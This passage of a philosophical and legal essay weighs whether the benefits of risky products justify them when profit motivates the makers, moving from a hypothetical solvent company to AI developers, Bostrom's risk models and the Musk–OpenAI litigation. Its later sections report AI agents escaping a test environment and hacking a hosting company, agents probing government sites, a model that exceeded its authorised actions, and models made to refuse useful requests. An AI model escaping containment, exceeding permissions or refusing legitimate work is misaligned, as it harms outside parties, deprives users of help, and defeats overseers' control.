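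The Court explained that judges have no licence to assess the wisdom of economic policy. In a passage quoted in *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999), it added that it never requires a legislature to state its reasons, and that challengers must rule out every conceivable basis for the law. In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, Stack (2007) contrasts this treatment of Congress with that of agencies.

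Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the test "tantamount to no review at all". He preferred to ask what motive one could reasonably presume Congress had, and thought it was respect for owners' freedom to use their own property. Nachbar's *The Rationality of Rational Basis Review* proposes a rule that would make legislatures reveal their goals, partly to improve democratic debate.

*Beach* is more lenient than any deeds theory. The Court said that the assumptions behind its justifications might be wrong but only had to be arguable. By that standard, a solvent company could defend itself by suggesting that its fumes might kill some parasite. A deeds theorist would require that the parasite exist, or at least that there be good evidence the fumes would destroy it.

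Most of the reasoning behind these rules does not carry over to private companies. In *Beach*, the Court deferred to an elected legislature, but the people who breathe the solvent did not elect its makers. *Chenery* protects Congress's choice of decision-maker and lets the agency decide again, but a company can make a new decision only about future sales, not about customers who have already died.

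The worry about convenient reasons does carry over, because anyone defending past conduct is tempted to improve the story. If a company first mentions the parasite after someone sues, its statement is weak evidence that it acted to save the 500. The solvent may still have saved those people, and the company may have known beforehand that the solvent would. We can establish whether both are true without trusting the company's account of its motives.

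### The same-decision test

When a decision had both a good and a bad reason behind it, judges sometimes ask what would have happened without the bad one. Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, told a radio station about a memorandum on how teachers should dress. His school board later refused to renew his contract, citing the call and obscene gestures he had once made to students. The courts treated the call as constitutionally protected speech. The trial court ordered the board to reinstate him because the call had played a "substantial part" in its decision.

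The Supreme Court set out a different test in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). The employee must first show that protected conduct was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer can then escape liability by showing that it would probably have made the same decision anyway. MTSU's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the "same-decision defense". The Court wanted to protect teachers from losing their jobs for speaking out, but it did not want a teacher with a poor record to make his job safer by calling a radio station.

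We could apply a similar test to the solvent companies by asking whether each would have released the solvent without the profit. The company in variant 5 would pass, and those in variants 3 and 4 would fail. But failing does not show that the release was unjustified. Doyle's protected speech was an excluded reason because the board was not allowed to punish Doyle for it, whereas profit is more plausibly a weak but permissible reason.

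Passing the test does not prove a good motive either. Suppose a board dismisses a teacher solely because of a protected call and never looks at the rest of his file. If he had not called, the board would have read the file and dismissed him for obscene gestures. The board passes the test, although the gestures played no part in its decision. The test is a sensible way to decide whether the teacher should get his job back, but a reasons theorist needs to know which considerations the board acted on.

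### When the stated reason is a pretext

A pretext is a reason someone gives to hide the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for an agency that would request it. The Court accepted that asking about citizenship could be a reasonable policy choice, but it sent the decision back because the explanation seemed contrived.

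*Chenery* assumes that the stated grounds are the real ones. Once evidence of pretext undermines that assumption, a court can no longer uphold the decision just because the stated grounds would have justified it.

Showing that a stated reason was a pretext does not establish the true reason, which may be shameful or merely embarrassing. Perales (2020) argues in *The Supreme Court again rejects flawed administrative action targeting Latinos* that the administration aimed both the census decision and the DACA decision at Latinos. The Court made no such finding in either case and would have needed further evidence to do so.

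If a solvent company falsely claims to have acted for the 500, a reasons theorist should stop treating the claim as evidence of motive and look at what the company did. A deeds theorist can still count the rescues, but she should check the company's figures more carefully, because a company that lies about its motive may also exaggerate the benefit.

### Inferring reasons from evidence

Evidence of a motive is useful only to the extent that it would be less likely if the agent had a different motive. Suppose we think a company is equally likely to have acted for the rescues or only for profit, and we then find an internal memo praising the rescues. Perhaps 80% of companies that acted for the rescues would have written one, but so would 40% of those that acted only for profit, because rescues make good publicity. The memo raises the odds that the company acted for the rescues from even to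 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

Suppose instead we find that the company kept selling at a loss in the region where the parasite lives. If 60% of companies that acted for the rescues would do this, but only 5% of those that acted for profit, the odds that the company acted for the rescues become 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. In a real case we would have to estimate these percentages, and people's estimates would differ. The calculation still shows why costly conduct is usually better evidence than approving words.

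An investigator can begin with records from the time of the decision, such as minutes, forecasts and messages between directors. Those written before anyone complained are the most useful, because their authors had less reason to prepare a defence. But careful people write with future readers in mind, and lawyers may advise them to leave out awkward matters. A document's purpose also affects its contents. Sales forecasts are about money, so we learn little from one that doesn't mention the parasite.

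It also helps to know what the company investigated before it acted. If it wanted to save people from the parasite, we would expect it to have asked where the parasite lived, how much solvent was needed and whether a harmless treatment already existed. A company that studied only the market for industrial cleaners probably had other aims. However, a regulator may have required the research, or the marketing department may have wanted it. A company that did no research may have been able to rely on good work by others. And directors who wanted only money, but refused to cause more deaths than they prevented, would also have checked how many people would be saved.

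Precautions show how much the company was willing to pay to protect the people it endangered. A company that bought the seal for the solvent's containers gave up £2.4 million to prevent eight deaths. If every family could have traced its loss to the solvent, buying the seal would not have been evidence of concern, since a greedy company would have bought it too. A company may also take a costly precaution to protect its reputation, or refuse one because it has run out of cash. Precautions are better evidence of concern for the people at risk than of a wish to help the people who benefit, since a company can be devoted to saving the 500 and careless about the ten.

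Events that separate the benefit from the profit are the most informative. Suppose again that the parasite lives only in one wet region, and that selling there loses £1 million a year while selling elsewhere earns £5 million. A company that cares only about profit will leave the wet region and keep selling everywhere else. It will then still cause eight of the ten expected deaths while giving up all 500 rescues.

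The benefit may also fail to appear, for example if the parasite becomes resistant to the fumes. The table shows what each kind of company would do if its motives stayed the same. It splits variant 5 in two because a company that would have released the solvent for the benefit alone might or might not also have released it for the profit alone.

| What would have been enough for the company | Profit disappears, benefit remains | Benefit disappears, profit remains |
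|---|---|---|
| Profit alone (variant 3) | Stops | Continues |
| Only both together (variant 4) | Stops | Stops |
| Benefit alone (variant 5) | Continues | Stops |
| Either one alone (also variant 5) | Continues | Continues |

Neither event alone shows what the company's motives were. A company that stops selling when the profit disappears may have cared about the benefit but not enough to pay for it. A company that continues when the benefit disappears did not need the benefit, but the benefit may still have been one of its reasons for starting. We would need to see both events, or find other evidence of what the company would have done.

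Both kinds of event can mislead in other ways. A company may accept losses in the wet region to win favour with a government that buys its other products. A company that wants to save lives may have to leave because the losses would bankrupt it. When the benefit fails, a company may withdraw the solvent only because it fears lawsuits, or keep selling it because it expects the benefit to return. Motives also change. If new directors take over after the release, their conduct shows what they care about and is only indirect evidence of why their predecessors acted.

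### What a company's reasons are

We may know everyone's motives and still not know why a company acted. The founder may want to destroy the parasite, while the directors want a successful business and the investors want a return. Similarly, AI companies may have founders who hope to cure disease and investors who hope to make money.

Legal scholars face the same problem with legislatures. *Legislative Purpose* (1992) defines the purpose of a law as the "preferred future" the legislature sought in enacting it, but also asks why we should suppose laws have purposes at all. Legislators may vote for the same law while preferring different futures.

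We could treat a company's reasons as those of whoever had authority to make the decision, usually the board. The reasons of a founder who has given up control would then not count, however sincere she is. Nor would those of investors who merely hope for profit, though their wishes would matter indirectly if the directors approved a product to stop them from withdrawing their money.

Members of a board may also disagree. Suppose a board of five needs three votes to release the solvent. Two directors vote for it only to save the 500, two vote for it only to make money, and one votes against. The release passes by four votes to one. If either the benefit or the profit had been absent, it would have received only two votes. The company therefore needed both reasons, like the company in variant 4, although no director did.

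A reasons theorist should therefore usually ask which considerations the company's decision depended on, rather than look for one motive that everybody shared. The answer does not settle how to judge the individual directors. On a theory like Simester's strict rule, the two who voted for the release to save the 500 may have been justified in doing so, while the two who voted for it to make money were not.

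## Whether AI's benefits justify risks taken for profit or prestige

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that would surpass people at most intellectual work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of one of them, Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate both how good and how bad the effects could be. So he knows of the danger and also cites a benefit that might outweigh it. We knew the size of the danger and the benefit in the solvent case, but nobody knows either for AI, and we also have to infer the developers' motives from incomplete evidence.

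### The argument from lives saved

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to quantify the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing.

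In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, like that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and life expectancy rises to 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

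These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer, although people go on dying in the meantime. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay once a system is ready is a few months to a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest during that delay, because researchers will have the real system to study. He therefore suggests reaching the capability quickly and pausing before full deployment.

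In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would count extinction as a greater loss, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could in theory be best by that standard if it lowered the risk. In a preface to the paper's forum version, he recommended not fixating on the specific numbers. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

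Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many could have come years earlier. He infers that more talent would produce more of them. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He calls his predictions guesses and says they could easily be wrong.

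### The charge of recklessness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nations should ban advanced AI worldwide. Nick Bostrom reports that they think superintelligence would mean almost certain doom. He says other critics think it would be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a 1 in 10 chance of annihilation.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the risk may exceed even Bostrom's 97% limit. A critic who puts the risk at 10% could instead object to the comparison with surgery, because a heart patient decides for himself, whereas an AI developer decides for everybody, including people who would refuse. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. If AI added 20 years to each life, someone with five years left would gain on average at any risk below 80%, but someone with 60 years left only at risks below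 25%. A launch that is a good gamble for old people could therefore be a bad one for young people. On Thorburn's view of authority, a private company would not be entitled to make that choice for both groups, even if the gamble were favourable on average.

Darryl Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, complains about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part. Slabe compares AI companies to Daedalus, who knew that heat melts wax and still used it to make wings for his son.

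The comparison comes close to a charge of recklessness, since Daedalus knew about the danger and went ahead. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". After such a warning, a developer can hardly claim that it did not know its agents might escape. But recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified, so the critics still have to address whether the benefits justify it.

### Which benefits the evidence supported

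A deeds theorist who judges risks by the available evidence will ask how likely the benefits were. Suppose AI has a probability *s* of giving everyone 1,400 years and a probability *x* of killing everyone, and that otherwise life expectancy stays at 40 years. The gamble raises life expectancy if 1,360*s* is greater than 40*x*, so *x* must be less than 34 times *s*. Even a 1% chance of success would outweigh a 33% chance of extinction. But if success means only 20 extra years, *x* must be less than half of *s*, so a 10% chance of success would outweigh only risks below 5%.

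Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, for which there is little direct evidence. Amodei cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. He calls it a proof of principle, but also a narrow tool in a narrow field.

More recent results are harder to assess. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Anthropic can claim credit only for what Claude added, such as a missing step or some saved time. Most patients will also benefit only if the discovery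 leads to a treatment.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reports OpenAI's warning that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. If most of the results are correct, they are evidence that AI can do original research. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in medicine, where checking a result can require waiting to see whether patients recover.

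We also have to judge each decision by the evidence available at the time. In 2017, OpenAI's founders could not cite anything like AlphaFold's later success with proteins, so their hopes for medicine were more speculative than Amodei's in 2024. A company that starts training a new model now can cite better evidence of the benefits, but it must also take the July attack into account.

Even good evidence that AI will cure diseases doesn't show how much any one company contributes. Suppose a company's participation brings forward by a month a successful superintelligence that would immediately end all deaths. The company would save about 5.1 million people, or 0.06% of a world population of eight billion. If speeding up development also raised the probability of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points, the expected deaths would exceed the lives saved.

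Developers sometimes answer critics by saying that a rival would build the same system anyway. If that is true, stopping would prevent less harm than the critics suppose, but the developer also cannot justify its work by benefits, such as cures, that the rival would have produced.

### Whether the benefits required the risk

Under the necessity condition, cures can justify only the risks that contribute to them. AlphaFold is evidence that some medical progress does not need a general-purpose system that can act on its own. If narrow tools could produce most of the cures, those cures would not justify the extra danger of building general agents.

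Amodei thinks narrow tools would not be enough. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people, and invents new methods. He argues that a program that only analyses data leaves most of the research process at its old speed. If he is right, the fastest progress requires general systems, but it does not follow that they need unrestricted access to the internet or the ability to break into other companies' computers.

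Bostrom accepts that narrow medical AI could change his conclusion. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does today. He thinks large reductions in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, because many treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. But he does not estimate the probability of such a breakthrough, which the comparison with narrow tools requires.

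The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against asking whether AI as a whole is beneficial. Fully autonomous agents might do more harm than good, he writes, while advanced medical diagnosis systems probably do more good than harm. We divided the solvent company's sales in the same way, region by region. A company that sells both a diagnostic system and a hacking agent cannot use the patients it saves to justify the hacking agent, unless the diagnostic system could not have existed without it. (Developers may reply that both come from the same underlying model, which is often true of the training but not of the decision to release each product.)

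Slower work might also secure the benefits at less risk. Bostrom's model uses a constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40. At that rate, if the risk of catastrophe is now 20%, waiting a year raises life expectancy only if it cuts the risk below about 18%. But 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 1 in 130. At this lower rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls below about 19.4%. Fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the model implies, and a developer needs less confidence in safety research to justify one.

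Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause also assumes that a finished system is reasonably safe during the pause. The July attack happened during internal testing, and Ramakrishnan says that a model may cause harm while a company is using it only internally. A pause before release reduces the danger only if the developer can contain the model in the meantime. Otherwise, it may be safer to slow down before the model has the dangerous abilities.

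### Evidence of motives at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its founders said they wanted AI to benefit humanity. It later set up a for-profit subsidiary. In 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which can pay investors but also has a stated public purpose. We can learn little about motives from either form. A founder devoted to curing disease might seek investors because donors would not give enough, and a founder who wanted to be rich might choose a public purpose because it attracts staff and goodwill.

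Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charitable mission. The case made some private documents public. Fortune (2026) quotes notes that Brockman wrote in September 2017, while the founders were arguing about control of the organisation. He asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

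Brockman wrote these notes years before anyone sued, and presumably did not expect the public to read them, so they are better evidence than a statement prepared for a court. They show that he was thinking about personal wealth, but not that it was all he wanted. The same passage mentions the freedom to choose, and a person can want both a cure for cancer and a billion dollars. The notes also concern OpenAI's control and legal form, not whether to endanger the public. Brockman testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), but we cannot infer from that amount how much the prospect of it moved him nine years earlier.

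In another note, from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say OpenAI was committed to remaining a non-profit. If it became a for-profit company three months later, he added, "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* pairs this note with an email from that September in which a board member told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the non-profit structure. The innocent reading is that Brockman did not want to make a promise OpenAI might not keep, but he may instead have known that Musk had already received a misleading assurance.

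Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that some interpretations of the notes were perhaps innocuous but that one would support Musk's claim of fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI litigation. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had picked out fragments and that the surrounding context gave them a very different meaning. Brockman later testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

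In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the jury did not find that OpenAI had acted lawfully. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* notes that the judge had made clear she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. The trial therefore ended without anyone having to prove why OpenAI's leaders were willing to take risks with other people's lives.

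Musk's own motives were also in dispute. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, since Musk had started his own AI company. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that the judge, in an earlier order, had mentioned evidence implying that Musk once considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. This is a reason to check what Musk says about Brockman, but it doesn't change the meaning of Brockman's notes.

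OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning to sell shares to the public, and what they tell investors will be poor evidence of their motives. A company has to tell investors how it expects to make money, so even a company devoted to medicine would write mainly about revenue. A statement that it would accept lower profits to make treatments available would be better evidence, especially if investors could hold the company to it.

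The leaders' writings about cures should be read with the same care as evidence of their motives. In the newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) passed on Bostrom's argument that longer and healthier lives could make the risk worth taking. This shows that Clark knew of the argument by February 2026, but not that it had persuaded him to help found the company years earlier. Amodei's essay is slightly better evidence of concern for patients, because he says that he and Anthropic have usually chosen to talk about risks instead of benefits. A company that wanted only publicity would probably have advertised the cures more. But the essay appeared when Anthropic had a commercial interest in public support for AI.

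Prestige is harder to separate from the benefit than money is. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might have for hastening advanced AI. Someone who wants to be famous for curing cancer has to cure it, so he pursues the cure as a means to fame. But someone who wants to be famous for building superintelligence first gets no such fame if a rival beats him, even if the rival's system finds the same cure only a month later than his would have. He therefore has a reason to hurry that does not depend on patients, and hurrying can make the system more dangerous.

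### Pauses, pledges and a shelved release

The companies' conduct in 2026 is also open to more than one reading. In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy that governs when it holds back dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

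OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the July attack, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

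OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

| Conduct | Innocent reading | Self-interested reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Stopping alone would let less careful companies take the lead without making anyone safer. | A pause would cost it customers and investors. |
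| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work after incidents | They had discovered dangers and wanted time to deal with them. | They feared lawsuits, regulation and further bad publicity. |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It put public safety before revenue. | A model that exceeds its instructions could damage customers and the company's reputation. |

The pauses are weak evidence of concern for the public, because a selfish company would also have had good reasons to pause after the July attack. They are still evidence that the companies will sometimes give up revenue, at least for a while. A pause would be stronger evidence of such concern if outsiders didn't know about the danger and a release would have been profitable even after any later claims for damages.

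Shelving the model matters more under the deeds test than under the reasons test. Bostrom argues that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change their plans, and OpenAI did so here. It avoided the risks of releasing the model, whether it acted from fear or conscience. Building the model or using it internally could still have been wrong if either created a danger that was not necessary to get the benefits.

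A serious argument for the change to Anthropic's pledge is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones may end up with the most advanced systems. But every company can think of itself as the careful one, and if all of them reason this way, nobody stops. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the outside evaluators and that Altman had promised to match this. An agreement that slowed every company at once would help the public, but it might also protect the companies already ahead.

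So far, the hope of medical benefits and the desire for profit have both given developers reason to build general agents. If, for example, narrow tools began to produce most of the cures, a developer who cared only about medicine would have much less reason to build general agents, while one who wanted profit or fame would probably keep building them.

### What each theory concludes

The finding may differ between developers, and even between people at the same company. Suppose AI's benefits outweigh the danger and could not be had more safely, and the evidence supports both claims. Under each theory, the verdict on a developer is then the same as the verdict on the solvent company in the same variant. All the theories justify a developer that would have acted for the benefit alone (variant 5). They also justify one that needed both the benefit and the profit or prestige in order to act (variant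 4), as long as the benefit helped motivate it.

The theories differ on whether a developer was justified if it knew of the benefit but acted only for profit or prestige (variant 3). It was justified under both deeds theories. It was also justified under Simester's lenient rule, because developers do not intend a catastrophe. Weighing perceived risks against all known reasons gives the same result, as does Gardner's original condition if profit or prestige is a permissible reason. Edwards would deny that the developer was justified.

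Variants 1 and 2, in which the company did not know of the benefit, do not fit Amodei and Clark, who knew of the hoped-for cures when they wrote. They might fit a narrower claim about a benefit the company had not foreseen, for example if it released a model to write advertisements and a hospital later found that the model could detect a rare disease. If nobody could have foreseen that benefit, only a deeds theory based on the actual facts, or Gardner's original condition, could count it.

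The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic belong in variant 3, 4 or 5. Brockman's notes are some evidence that money mattered to him, but someone in variant 5 may also want money, as long as he would have gone ahead without it. Amodei's essay fits all three variants, since a person can sincerely believe in a benefit that would not have been enough to make him act.

The choice between these variants matters only if the risk was necessary for the benefits and the benefits outweigh it. If the developer could have obtained the same cures with a narrow tool, or with a delay that saved more lives than it lost, the extra risk was not justified on the evidence, even if the developer's motives were good. A developer in variant 5 that sincerely but unreasonably believes its system is safe may have a defence if we weigh risks only as the agent perceives them, but it does not meet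 Edwards's condition.

### How the law would treat the benefits

Tort law deals with compensation for wrongs. Ramakrishnan says the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. Some scholars would prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard partly because it can take account of benefits to people who do not pay the developer for them.

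Suppose a diagnostic chatbot saves 100 patients a year, contributes to five deaths through plausible mistakes, and earns its developer £5 million. If a court awards £2 million for each death, the developer owes £10 million a year under strict liability and will withdraw the chatbot. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for these deaths if it took reasonable care, so it can keep offering the chatbot, which saves 100 patients a year.

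Supporters of strict liability reply that the government could subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work. A general subsidy would help the developer stay in business, but the developer could still save money by making its model refuse any useful request that might lead to a claim. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would correct this, and he does not expect legislators to enact one.

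On Ramakrishnan's account, negligence law resembles an evidence-based deeds theory. It counts benefits that a developer can foresee, whether or not the developer wants them, so it should treat a greedy company and a charitable one alike if they release the same chatbot with the same precautions. Ramakrishnan also sees a serious weakness in relying on liability alone. A developer that investigates a danger may produce evidence against itself, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage it from investigating. He therefore wants governments or neutral experts to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

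Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which is a problem when an AI agent does the harm. Slabe points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not legal persons, and that corporate liability in the United States and England requires a human being whose state of mind the law can attribute to the company. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating a company's AI like an employee and inferring a culpable state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe thinks such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that this approach ignores how good the company's safeguards were.

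Slabe would instead create an offence of failing to prevent harm, modelled on a British law about fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only for internal use. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof on the defendant. The prosecution would not have to show that anyone at the company was greedy, or even aware of the danger.

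Slabe would allow the defence partly because of AI's benefits. He argues that strict liability usually applies to activities with few uses, such as transporting nuclear waste, whereas AI has many. He also argues that convicting careful companies would deter some of the work society wants. But a company could not excuse a missing safeguard just by pointing to cures AI might produce. It would need to show that the safeguard was unreasonable, perhaps because delaying a treatment would have led to more deaths than the safeguard was likely to prevent.

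Motive might matter more if prosecutors charged an executive with recklessness under existing law. If she knew of good evidence that her company's system would lead to a cure, her reasons for wanting it would hardly matter. If the evidence was weak, she would have to rely more on the *purpose* of the work, like the researcher with the untested vaccine. The prosecution could then use notes like Brockman's to argue that medicine was never her purpose.
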